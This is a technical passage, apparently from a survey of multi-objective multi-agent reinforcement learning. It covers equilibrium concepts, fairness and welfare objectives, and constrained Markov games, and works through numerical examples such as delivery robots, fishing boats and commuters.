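Another way to restore equilibria is to let players randomise differently. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) defines a hierarchical strategy, in which a player first draws a mixed strategy at random and then follows it. The player applies the utility function to the average payoff under each mixed strategy, then averages these utilities over the random draw. The paper proves that an equilibrium in hierarchical strategies exists whenever the utility functions are continuous.

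In the (Im)balancing act, player 1 can toss a coin once and then choose L every time or R every time. If player 2 always chooses M, the average payoff is either (3, 1) or (1, 3). Either way, player 1's utility is 10 and player 2's is 3, and player 2 can't do better without knowing how the coin landed. This is an equilibrium, but it only makes sense if player 2 must commit in advance. If player 2 could see player 1 repeatedly choosing L, player 2 could switch to R and move the payoff to (2, 2). Röpke and colleagues suggest auctions as an application, where bidders might have to give an automated auctioneer one strategy for many rounds.

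### The shared gym

Players in the same game may also use different criteria. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* gives the example of two residents who share a small gym with a treadmill and some weights. The payoffs are cardiovascular health and strength, and both residents have to wait if they choose the same equipment. One resident is a casual visitor, whose payoff vector is listed first.

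| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitor runs** | (4, 1), (4, 1) | (5, 1), (1, 4) |
| **Visitor lifts** | (1, 4), (5, 1) | (1, 3), (1, 3) |

The visitor comes occasionally, so judges each workout, with utility p₁² + p₂. Running is worth 17 or 26 to the visitor and lifting 5 or 4, so the visitor always runs. The athlete trains regularly, so judges the average, with utility p₁ · p₂. Always running or always lifting would give the athlete a utility of 4. Doing each half the time gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which has a utility of 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the visitor runs and the athlete splits the time equally between running and lifting.

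If a designer wrongly applied ESR to the athlete, every training plan would appear to be worth 4 when the visitor runs. The designer would have no reason to recommend a balanced plan over one that builds no strength.

A pure equilibrium under SER remains an equilibrium if some players switch to ESR. If all utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria don't depend on which criterion each player uses, so nobody needs to know this. The athlete's utility function isn't quasiconvex, because a mixture of the two exercises is better than either alone.

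### What learning agents do

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues also ran learning agents on the (Im)balancing act under SER. The agents estimated the payoff vector of each action and used a numerical solver to find their best mixture of actions. Over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds, the agents did not settle on stable policies. Late in training, they mostly moved among the three outcomes with payoff vector (2, 2), which suit player 2.

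The agents did better with outside advice. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a signal with a recommended action, and no player gains by departing from it if the others follow theirs. Under SER, this equilibrium has two versions. In the single-signal version, players judge the average payoff given the recommendation they received. This would suit households that decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance while one electricity price applies for an hour or more. In the multi-signal version, recommendations change from round to round, and players judge the average payoff over all of them.

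The signal for the (Im)balancing act always recommended M to player 2. It recommended L to player 1 with probability 0.75 and R with probability 0.25. In the single-signal version, player 1 expects (3, 1) or (1, 3), both of which give a utility of 10, and cannot gain by switching. Player 2 expects an average of (2.5, 1.5), which gives a utility of 3.75. Switching to L would reduce player 2's utility to 1.75, and switching to R would leave it unchanged.

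However, the definition only allows switches to another single action. If player 2 ignored the advice and chose M and R equally often, the average would be (2, 2), worth 4. A signal that recommended L and R to player 1 equally often would not have this weakness, because player 2 would already expect (2, 2). In the multi-signal version, this game has no correlated equilibrium, because player 1 would again want to move the overall average away from (2, 2).

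In the experiments, agents had to follow the advice for 500 rounds and could then choose freely. Agents that judged each recommendation separately kept returning to the advice. Player 2 did so even though the slightly better mixture was available, perhaps because it had explored R too rarely to discover it. The agents gradually abandoned the advice when they judged the average over all recommendations.

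A third game had three pure equilibria, one of them worse for both players than the other two. Without advice, the agents reached one of the three about 95% of the time, with average utilities of 13.98 and 4.38. A signal that switched randomly between the two better equilibria raised the averages to 14.99 and 5.

### Learning about the other player

Agents may know one another's payoffs but not one another's utility functions, so they can't easily predict what the others will do. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, tested whether it helps to learn about the opponent. They compared three kinds of learner:

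- a basic learner that treats the opponent as part of the environment
- a modeller that estimates the opponent's policy from its last 100 actions
- an anticipating learner that also predicts how the opponent will change its policy next

The anticipating learner fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the opponent's past policy changes, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's utility function. The tests covered five games, with 30 runs of 3,000 rounds each. As before, player 1's utility function was p₁² + p₂² and player 2's was p₁ · p₂.

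Three of the games had equilibria, and the learners usually found one. In two of these games, the players preferred different equilibria. If only one player modelled the other, play shifted towards the equilibrium the modeller preferred. Anticipation sometimes helped further, but looking more steps ahead did not. An idealised version that knew the opponent's policy and utility function reached the better equilibria about 99% of the time, and a realistic version called LOLAM behaved very similarly.

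The other two games, the (Im)balancing act and a version without M, have no equilibrium. *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, 2020) summarises earlier tests in which modelling the opponent had no effect or reduced utility in such games. In the later study, both the basic learners and those that modelled their opponent reached outcomes that favoured player 2. When both players used LOLAM in the (Im)balancing act, player 1 chose L and R about equally often and player 2 chose M. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues describe this as a compromise that approximates a correlated equilibrium, reached without any signal.

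The outcome LOLAM reached is a compromise only if each round is judged separately, which gives player 1 a utility of 10 and player 2 a utility of 3. The average payoff is (2, 2), so under SER, the criterion the agents were meant to maximise, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 4. That is the worst possible result for player 1 and the best for player 2, and the simpler learners achieved the same. LOLAM made play more stable, but there is no reason to call the outcome fairer under the criterion used in the experiment.

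Röpke and colleagues also tested fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action. They used it on a pricing game between two firms, which they had translated into a game with vector payoffs. With prices limited to between 1 and 30, the firms consistently reached one of two equilibria after about 150 rounds, with one firm charging about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. When Röpke and colleagues raised the minimum price to 4, both firms charged about 22.99. This is an equilibrium of the restricted game but not of the original one, so a poor translation can introduce equilibria that the original game doesn't have.

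### Games with many states

In a multi-step game, "each outcome" can mean each step's reward or the total return of an episode. Lin and colleagues define ESR by applying the utility function at every step. Suppose an episode has two steps, with rewards (0, 2) and (2, 0), and utility is again the product. Applying it at each step gives 0 + 0 = 0, while applying it to the undiscounted total gives u(2, 2) = 4. The per-step definition wouldn't suit a commuter who judges the journey as a whole.

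The step-by-step version is an ordinary Markov game with u(r) as its reward, so the usual existence results apply. They also apply to utility functions of the total return if the episode has a fixed length and the state includes running totals.

SER is harder, and in 2020 Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues wrote that little was known about equilibria in sequential games of this kind. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2024) has since provided a partial answer. It describes each agent's behaviour by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If each agent's utility is continuous and is a concave function of its own occupancy measure, an equilibrium exists in which every agent's policy depends only on the current state. Concave means that the utility of a weighted average of two occupancy measures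 is at least as high as the same weighted average of their utilities.

This covers SER with continuous concave utility functions. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent's average return on each objective is a weighted sum of its occupancies, so a concave function of the returns is also a concave function of the occupancies. The same argument does not cover player 1 in the (Im)balancing act. That game still has no equilibrium when it is repeated forever with policies that ignore the past.

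Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, give a simpler existence proof and extend the result to utilities that depend on several agents' occupancies. They also state that some equilibrium remains an equilibrium whatever state the game starts in. An example with one agent shows that this can't be true for every concave utility function. Suppose a robot's user wants its average returns on two objectives, V₁ and V₂, to be as close as possible, so the utility is −(V₁ − V₂)². The robot moves from state C to A or B with equal probability, and then stays there. Each step in A gives a reward of (1, 0), while in B the robot can choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it starts in C, it should always choose (0, 1) in B, to make up for the times it lands in A. If it starts in B, it should choose each option half the time, so no single policy for B is best in both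 cases.

The example also shows why these games are difficult to solve. The value of a reward in B depends on what happens in A, so the robot can't work out its best policy one state at a time, as Q-learning and similar methods require. Gemp and colleagues instead adjust all the policies together to reduce an upper bound on how much any agent could gain by deviating. The method worked well in their experiments, but it requires a full model of the environment and isn't guaranteed to converge.

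Barakat and colleagues prove that agents can learn an approximate equilibrium in potential games, where a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its policy, as in a team with one shared utility function. If each agent follows the gradient of its own utility, the number of updates needed to get within ε of an equilibrium, on average over training, grows as 1/ε². If the agents have to estimate these gradients using a simulator that can start from any state, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) presents algorithms for games between two players with directly opposed interests, in which the players take turns learning. For agents whose interests only partly conflict, Gemp and colleagues guarantee that an equilibrium exists if utilities are concave, but neither learning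 result shows that agents will find it.

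## Agents with different preferences: stable and fair outcomes

Checking whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium requires knowing what each agent wants, but agents may be unable to state their utility functions or may have reason to keep them private. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that an algorithm looking for a stable joint policy must then also learn about the agents' preferences. Another option is to define stability without reference to any particular weights.

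### Pareto-Nash equilibrium

A joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no agent, by changing its own policy alone, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. In symbols, no agent i has a policy πᵢ′ for which Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) Pareto-dominates Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ). This definition reduces to Pareto optimality when there is only one agent and to Nash equilibrium when there is only one objective. Lin and colleagues trace the concept to a 1959 paper by Lloyd Shapley and F. D. Rigby on one-shot games with vector payoffs, and extend it to Markov games of fixed length.

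Suppose that X takes a taxi alone and Y takes the train. X could save money by switching to the train, but would lose 20 minutes. Y could save 20 minutes by joining X, but would pay 10 instead of 5. Neither can improve on one objective by switching without doing worse on the other, so this is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. We can establish this without knowing how much either commuter values their time.

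Lin and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many agents, states, actions and steps has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if agents may randomise. Combining each agent's objectives into a weighted sum, with any positive weights, produces a game that has a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could deviate from this equilibrium and improve one objective without worsening another, its weighted sum would rise, because every weight is positive. That would contradict the Nash condition, so the equilibrium is also Pareto-Nash.

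### Why weighted sums find all of them

Conversely, every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for some choice of strictly positive weights, which may differ between agents. The Pareto-Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the games that strictly positive weights can produce.

Proving this takes more work in a Markov game than in a one-shot game, because an agent's value is not a linear function of its policy. An agent that moves right with probability p at each of two steps, for example, ends up two squares to the right with probability p². Lin and colleagues get around this by describing behaviour with occupancy measures, which here give separate probabilities for each step. Their argument has four steps:

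1. Hold the other agents' policies fixed, so that the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem with several objectives.
2. The possible occupancy measures are those that satisfy a finite list of linear conditions. No probability is negative, the agent begins in the starting state, and the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there from the step before. Together these conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat faces like a polygon or a cube.
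3. The agent's value on each objective is a weighted sum of its occupancies, so the value vectors it can reach also form a polytope.
4. Every Pareto-optimal point of a polytope maximises some weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. Repeating the argument for each agent gives a full set of weights.

The last step depends on the flat faces. If the reachable values formed a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin, the point (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but only a weighted sum with zero weight on the second objective would select it.

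Without randomisation, a policy can be undominated even though no weighted sum selects it, as with the delivery robots' middle policy.

Anyone with a solver for ordinary Markov games can find a Pareto-Nash equilibrium by choosing positive weights for the objectives and running the solver. Which equilibrium they find depends on the weights and the solver.

Lin and colleagues consider the concept better suited to Markov games than equilibria based on fixed utility functions, partly because equilibria under SER may not exist. They also object that ESR can select a policy whose average outcome is dominated. Suppose an agent can choose (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) or (1, 0), and its utility is √v₁ + √v₂. ESR selects the first option, which has a utility of about 1.26, while the others have 1. Tossing a coin between the other two gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives, but this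 matters only to a user who cares about averages.

### The weak version

An algorithm rarely finds an exact equilibrium, so researchers need to measure how close it came. In an ordinary game, they use the Nash gap, the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone. With vector rewards, the gain is a vector, and a natural measure is the gain under the positive weights that make it smallest.

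Lin and colleagues show with a one-player example that this measure can be misleading. The player has two actions, with rewards (0, 0) and (1, 0), and always chooses the first. This is not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because switching improves the first objective without worsening the second. If the player switches with probability p and puts weight w on the first objective, the weighted gain is wp. This gain is positive for any positive w and p, but it approaches zero as w does. The measured gap is therefore zero even though the policy is not an equilibrium.

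A gap of zero does guarantee a weaker property. In a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no agent can improve all of its objectives at once by changing its policy alone. The corresponding gap is

max over agents and deviations of minᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the agent's gain on objective i. It is zero exactly at the weak equilibria, which are the Nash equilibria of games whose weights may include zeros. In a known model, a computer can calculate it by solving one linear program per agent.

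The weak gap is at most the Nash gap for any choice of weights, since the smallest gain can't exceed a weighted average of the gains. So an approximate Nash equilibrium for one set of weights is also an approximate weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium. But a small weak gap guarantees little by itself, since the gap in the example would still be zero if the second reward were (100, 0).

### Exploring before preferences are known

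Traffic controllers may need to weight their objectives differently at rush hour and at night, and these weights may not have been chosen when training starts. The transitions and reward vectors do not depend on the weights, so Lin and colleagues separate learning about the environment from choosing how to act in it.

In the first phase, the agents ignore their real rewards and all receive an exploration reward that is large for states and joint actions they have rarely tried. A central planner picks the joint action with the highest optimistic estimate of this reward. An equilibrium would not be enough, because a team can settle into one that explores less than it could. This phase produces an estimated model of the game. In the second phase, somebody supplies weights for each agent, and a solver computes a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game without collecting more data.

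If rewards on each objective lie between 0 and 1, the number of exploration episodes needed grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

H⁴S²A/ε²,

where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and ε the permitted error. With high probability, the second phase then returns a joint policy within ε of a Nash equilibrium for every possible set of weights, including weights chosen after seeing the data. This is a stronger promise than a small weak gap, because it limits what each agent could gain under its own weights.

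One dataset can serve all weights because a weighted average of estimation errors is never larger than the largest of them. No deviation gains anything in the estimated game, so if every policy's estimated value is within η of its true value, no deviation can gain more than 2η in the true game. Lin and colleagues also give an algorithm for weights known in advance, and its data requirement grows at the same rate.

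The required data is still proportional to the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method also assumes central data collection and an exact solver for Nash equilibria in games where agents' interests only partly conflict. Computing such equilibria is hard even in one-shot games, so the result limits the data needed but not the computing time. The solver may also return only one of several equilibria for the same weights, so the user may not see them all.

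### Tests of preference-free exploration

Lin and colleagues first checked their theory on small games. As predicted, the weak gap never exceeded the Nash gap, and it was zero up to rounding error when they solved the weighted games exactly.

They then built four environments, each with two agents, two objectives and a valuable option that random exploration almost never finds. In one, predators can catch hares near their starting point or walk to a distant den for a stag worth ten times as much. In another, a negotiator who makes low demands for 12 rounds in a row earns a reputation that benefits both sides. The methods used the same basic learner and differed only in how they explored. Each was trained ten times and tested on 60 sets of weights. The table shows the average gain that the better-placed agent could find by deviating (lower is better) and the agents' average utility (higher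 is better).

| Environment | Gain from deviating, two-phase method | Best alternative | Average utility, two-phase method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 10.5 | 25.5 | 19.2 | 4.4 |
| Traffic signals | 7.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| Resource race | 3.1 | 15.5 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| Negotiation | 5.8 | 18.5 | 77.9 | 61.9 |

The two-phase method reached the valuable options in 30% to 48% of its training episodes, while methods without an exploration bonus reached them in less than 0.05%. When Lin and colleagues made these options easy to reach, the advantage disappeared. In the easier predator game, training with fixed equal weights produced more stable policies than the two-phase method: the average gain from deviating was 1.7, compared with 6.8. The two-phase method therefore helps when good outcomes are hard to find, a narrower benefit than handling preferences better.

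The policies also fell short of equilibrium. With the least favourable weights in the predator game, one agent could gain 43.4 by deviating, more than twice the average utility. Lin and colleagues explain that the predators often settled on having only one of them hunt, whatever their weights. The tested version trained the agents by Q-learning in the second phase, whereas the theorem assumes that a solver computes an equilibrium. The search for profitable deviations could miss some, so the true gaps may be larger.

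A neural-network version scored higher than MOMAPPO and PCN on average utility and hypervolume in two MOMAland tasks. These results do not test the two-phase idea, because this version adds an exploration bonus to a weighted reward instead of exploring first without weights. Lin and colleagues also did not measure how stable its policies were.

### Does the concept admit too much?

In the (Im)balancing act from the previous section, the two objectives always add up to 4. Any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so every joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. The same game has no Nash equilibrium under SER with the players' actual utility functions. It is easier to guarantee that a Pareto-Nash equilibrium exists because the concept can rule out so few joint policies.

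Wang and colleagues, who developed PCMA, make this objection for cooperative teams. In their example, two agents each choose a number with some random noise, and each can set its average anywhere between −1 and 1. Both receive the same reward vector. Raising either average always improves the first objective and worsens the second, so every joint policy of this kind is Pareto-Nash. Yet the agents trade one objective for the other at different rates, so moving together from (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.25) improves the first objective by about 1.6% and the second by about 5.3%.

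A two-robot game shows the same effect with larger differences. Each robot can be fast or frugal, and the entries are the team's speed and the energy it saves.

| | Robot 2 fast | Robot 2 frugal |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 fast** | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| **Robot 1 frugal** | (1, 1) | (0, 4) |

A robot that switches from frugal to fast always gains speed and loses energy, so all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria. One of them is (1, 1), although the team could have (3, 3) if both robots switched.

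One can reply that an equilibrium concept identifies stable outcomes, which need not be good ones. Nash equilibria can be poor too, as when two commuters both take the train although both would rather share a taxi.

This reply is correct, but the two concepts differ in how many outcomes they exclude. If both robots put the same weight on speed, between 1/4 and 3/4, the only Nash equilibrium is (3, 3). The outcome (1, 1) is stable only if robot 1 puts a weight of at most 1/4 on speed and robot 2 at least 3/4, but a team with one utility function can't have two different weights. Pareto-Nash equilibrium is useful for describing which outcomes could be stable under some preferences, but choosing among them requires the weights or some other standard. Lin and colleagues reported average utility alongside the gain from deviating because a method that settles for a stable but poor outcome can look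 good if judged only by the gain from deviating.

### Private preferences

Agents may know their own weights but not those of others. Game theorists model this as a Bayesian game, in which each agent has private information and beliefs about what the others know. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best it can do given those beliefs.

*Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can reach such an equilibrium only if they have access to one another's utility functions or a structured model of them. The paper states three theorems for agents that use weighted sums. If each agent knows only that the others' weights are uniformly distributed, the usual equilibrium concept does not apply. If agents can see one another's weights before acting, an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium also exists if each agent's weights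 depend in a fixed, continuous way on what that agent observes, as when a traveller who is running late cares more about time.

The commuting game is a counterexample to the first theorem as stated. Suppose each commuter's weight on cost, w, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only that commuter knows it. If the other commuter takes the taxi with probability q, the taxi costs 15 − 10q more than the train on average, so it is the better choice when w < 20/(35 − 10q). If both commuters take the taxi whenever their weight is below t, then q = t, and solving t = 20/(35 − 10t) gives t ≈ 0.72. Neither can do better than follow this rule if the other does, so it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and neither needs to know the other's weight. Auction theory also studies bidders who know only how their rivals' valuations are distributed.

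Learning about other agents' preferences may still make training easier. Li and colleagues propose two methods. In one, every agent receives everybody's weights as an input, which requires communication while the agents are in use. The other, agent attention, shares this information only during training:

1. The critic turns each agent's observation, action and weights into a list of numbers.
2. For each agent, an attention mechanism calculates how relevant every agent is to it and combines their lists accordingly.
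3. From the combined list, the critic estimates that agent's return on each objective.
4. The agent's policy learns from these estimates but receives only the agent's own observation, from which its weights follow.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on nine simulated tasks with ten training runs each. In every run, the weights depended on observations. Agent attention had the highest average utility on all nine tasks and the highest hypervolume on six. The table shows average utility on the four MOMAland tasks.

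| Task | Own weights only | Single-score MADDPG | Everyone's weights as input | Agent attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 161 | 398 | 256 | 528 |
| Escort | 290 | 316 | 570 | 614 |
| Package-carrying walkers | −102 | −101 | −31 | −26 |
| Surround | 226 | 405 | 436 | 616 |

Agents that saw everyone's weights did better on all nine tasks than agents that saw only their own, although the difference was negligible on one. This supports the practical claim that such information helps, but the information isn't sufficient for good performance, since agents that had it did worse on the Catch task than MADDPG, which learns from a single score. The experiments don't establish that the agents reached an equilibrium, because Li and colleagues measured average utility, not what an agent could gain by deviating.

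### Fair outcomes can be unstable

Judging a method by the agents' average utility implies a choice about how to weigh one agent against another. A social welfare function makes this choice explicit by combining the agents' utilities into one number for the group. Common functions are the sum, the minimum and the product.

In the quest example, the sum selected the forest and the minimum selected the harbour. The products of the players' true utilities are 3,312 for the forest, 2,352 for the castle and 3,844 for the harbour, so the product also selects the harbour. An advantage of the product is that its choice doesn't depend on the units of each player's utility. If player 2 reported utilities twice as large, the sum would switch to the castle, but every product would double, so the product would still select the harbour. However, the product requires positive utilities, and its choice depends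 on each player's zero point.

Other rules lie between these. One is the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum that gives the worst-off agent the largest weight. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it alongside the minimum and the product. Rădulescu and colleagues mention a more cautious rule, Lorenz optimality, which excludes an outcome if another has at least the same total and distributes it more fairly. Under this rule, the players would discard the castle and choose between the forest and the harbour.

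Choosing a welfare function doesn't make agents comply with the result. Suppose two fishing boats share a lake, and each can limit its catch or overfish. The entries are the boats' utilities.

| | Boat 2 limits its catch | Boat 2 overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat 1 limits its catch** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Boat 1 overfishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The sum, the minimum and the product are all highest when both boats limit their catch. But each boat gains 1 by overfishing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to overfish. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which self-interest leads the players to an outcome that is worse for both than cooperating.

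A binding agreement would solve the problem. Rădulescu and colleagues note that negotiation can reach outcomes that are better for everyone than any stable one, if the parties must keep to the deal. An authority could also fine boats more than 1 for overfishing, so that both would do better to limit their catch. Such payments are harder to design when the authority doesn't know the agents' utilities. The usual methods then require agents to state their preferences exactly, and can ensure that nobody benefits from lying only if the policies are optimal or nearly optimal.

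A designer who trains all the agents can change their rewards. Inequity aversion, for example, subtracts one penalty from an agent's reward when others receive more and another when others receive less, as *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) explains. If a boat loses half of any advantage it has over the other, its reward for overfishing alone falls from 4 to 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. It then gains nothing by overfishing while the other boat limits its catch, so limiting the catch together becomes an equilibrium.

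Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, instead have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own payoff plus a times the logarithm of the other's. With a = 1, both agents maximise the product. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the cooperator's payoff in that case. If T > R, cooperation is an equilibrium when

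a ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

For the boats this is log(4/3)/log 3, or about 0.26, so each boat needs to give the other's payoff only about a quarter of the weight it gives its own. The formula doesn't exclude other equilibria, and overfishing by both boats is also stable for any a below 1, so they could keep overfishing.

### Fairness in learning experiments

Xu and colleagues extended this objective to Markov games by replacing payoffs with expected returns, and tested it in CleanUp, a simulated game with seven agents. Agents earn rewards only for collecting apples, but apples stop growing if the river becomes too polluted, and an agent can't clean the river and collect apples at the same time.

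When all agents maximised the product, they collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. When they maximised the sum, they collected about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient in that case was close to 0.8, where 0 means everyone receives the same and the value approaches 1 as one agent takes everything.

This result is surprising because the sum objective rewards the total number of apples collected. Agents that maximise it should collect at least as many apples as any others, so the shortfall reflects a failure to learn rather than a fault in the goal. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to agents receiving credit under the sum for apples that others collect, whatever they do themselves. The product objective divides each agent's learning signal by its expected return, which reduces the influence of agents that already do well. Consistent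 with this explanation, agents that gave others' payoffs a weight of 0.7 collected more apples than agents with a weight of 1, although the harvest fell with a weight of 0.2.

A later study by the same group used a stronger learning method. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), one parameter, α, covers all three welfare functions. The agents maximise the sum of U(x) over their expected returns x, where

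U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α) if α ≠ 1, and U(x) = log x if α = 1.

Maximizing the α-fair objective means maximizing the sum of the agents' returns when α = 0, and is equivalent to maximizing their product when α = 1. As α grows, it approaches maximizing the smallest return. In training, each agent's learning signal has a weight roughly proportional to 1/x^α, where x is that agent's expected return. If one agent's expected return is 4 and another's is 1, the first agent's signal has a quarter of the second's weight when α = 1 and a sixteenth when α = 2.

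The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the changes already made. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the fair objective and that the policies it approaches are Nash equilibria. The proof requires rewards to be positive and bounded, and agents to see the full state.

They tested two practical versions in CleanUp and in Harvest, where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In Harvest, agents trained with the fair versions collected slightly more apples than agents trained on the sum with the same algorithms, and the apples were spread more evenly among them. In CleanUp, the apples were again spread more evenly, but the agents collected barely more of them, and the group's earlier product-based method seemed to do better than the new ones. The large advantage in the first study was therefore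 probably due in large part to a weak method for maximising the sum. A higher α generally gave more equal results, but above 1 training became unstable because it depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst.

These equilibria are proved for agents that all maximise the same fair objective. If the two fishing boats were trained this way and their owners later retrained them for individual profit, each boat would again gain by overfishing.

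## Constraints as distinct from objectives

A fisheries authority could ask the owners of the two boats to weigh the health of the fish stock against their catch, or it could set a quota. If the owners weigh the two, the fish stock is an objective, so more fish in the lake is always better and somebody must decide how much catch to give up for it. A quota makes the fish stock a constraint, so the boats may catch any amount up to the quota but no more, and a boat gets no credit for staying far below it.

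The delivery robots show how much this choice matters. Their fast, middle and frugal policies are worth (4, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4) on speed and energy saved. If the robots may not randomise, the company's instructions lead to these policies:

| Instruction | Policy |
|---|---|
| Maximise speed plus w times the energy saved | fast if w < 1, frugal if w > 1 |
| Maximise speed, but save at least 2 units of energy | middle |
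| Maximise energy saved, and use speed only to break ties | frugal |

The weight w acts as a fixed penalty on energy use, and no value of w selects the middle policy. A strict priority, as in the last row, lets speed count only between policies that save equal amounts of energy. A constraint gives energy precedence up to the limit and no importance beyond it. (A penalty of more than 2 per unit of shortfall would also select the middle policy. But the shortfall depends on the policy's total saving, so the robots couldn't add it up step by step as they can with a weighted sum.)

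### Constrained Markov games

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with one or more cost functions, each of which has a limit. Every joint action produces costs as well as rewards. If Cⱼ(π) is the expected total of cost j under joint policy π, and αⱼ is its limit, then π is feasible when

Cⱼ(π) ≤ αⱼ for every cost j.

In a constrained Nash equilibrium, the joint policy is feasible, and no agent gains by changing its own policy alone to one that keeps the joint policy feasible. For example, if a quota rules out overfishing, two boats that both limit their catch are in equilibrium. Each would still gain by breaking the quota, but the definition excludes such changes. Because the definition assumes compliance, somebody outside the game has to enforce the limit.

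A constraint can limit a long-run average, apply at every step, or cap the probability of a violation. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first kind, in which two hunters must spend a certain fraction of their time resting. Suppose a robot draws 20 watts in half of its steps and 80 watts in the rest. It meets an average limit of 50 watts but breaks a limit of 60 watts per step half of the time. It would also break a rule that allowed it to exceed 60 watts in at most 5% of steps.

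A limit on an expected total can sometimes also limit a probability. If the expected number of collisions is at most 0.1, the probability of any collision is also at most 0.1, because the chance of at least one collision can't exceed the expected number. Most of the theory concerns limits on expected totals or long-run averages, which are easier to handle because they add up over time.

*On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) distinguishes constraints that each player has separately from constraints that all players share, such as a cap on the total emissions of several countries. Whether a player meets a separate constraint may still depend on what others do. For example, a driver who must avoid collisions can't guarantee this alone.

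### Setting limits instead of weights

The case for constraints is partly practical. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that each choice of weights leads to a different Pareto-optimal policy, with no simple relation between a weight and the resulting performance. An engineer who wants a robot's battery to last until evening knows the requirement, but not how much reward to subtract for each unit of charge used. Paternain and colleagues think that finding this number by trial and error may be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

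This argument is strongest when the requirement really is a threshold. A company that pays a fixed price for energy is better off with a weighted sum, because a limit would stop it from buying more energy when that was worthwhile. A limit can also be impossible to meet, whereas a weighted sum always has some best policy.

### Lagrange multipliers

The standard way to handle constraints brings weights back, but lets the algorithm choose them. A Lagrange multiplier λ is a price on breaking a constraint. For one reward and one cost, the combined score is

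L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ(α − C(π)),

where V is the expected return and λ can't be negative. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price:

1. Keep λ fixed and train the agents on the reward minus λ times the cost, which is an ordinary problem without constraints.
2. Measure the expected cost of the resulting policy.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit. If it is below, lower λ, but not past zero.
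4. Repeat.

For any multiplier λ, the highest combined score is an upper bound on the return of the best feasible policy, because the second term never lowers a feasible policy's score. The best multiplier gives the lowest such bound, and the duality gap is the difference between this bound and the return of the best feasible policy.

The delivery robots have a duality gap if they can't randomise. With a minimum saving of 2, the combined scores are 4 − λ for the fast policy, 2 for the middle one and 1 + 2λ for the frugal one. The maximum of these scores is lowest at λ = 1, where the fast and frugal policies both score 3. The best feasible policy is the middle one, with a speed of 2, so the gap is 1. If the robots instead share a biased coin that selects the fast policy with probability 2/3 and the frugal policy otherwise, their average speed is 3 and their average saving is 2, so the gap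 disappears.

### Why one agent has no gap

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for any single agent that may randomise, provided rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. (Optimisation researchers call this requirement Slater's condition.) Like the proof about Pareto-Nash equilibria, theirs works with occupancy measures (how often the agent takes each action in each state):

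1. The agent's return and its costs are weighted sums of its occupancies.
2. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so any average of two of them belongs to some policy.
3. For any two policies, there is therefore a third whose return and costs are the averages of theirs.
4. It follows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. Loosening the limit by one unit helps less and less as the limit gets looser.
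5. A straight line can touch a concave curve at any point without crossing it. The slope of the line at the actual limit is the best multiplier, and because the line touches the curve, the bound is exact.

The multiplier λ measures how much return the agent would gain per unit if the limit were slightly looser. For robots with a shared coin, each unit of energy they no longer have to save adds 1 to their speed, which matches λ = 1.

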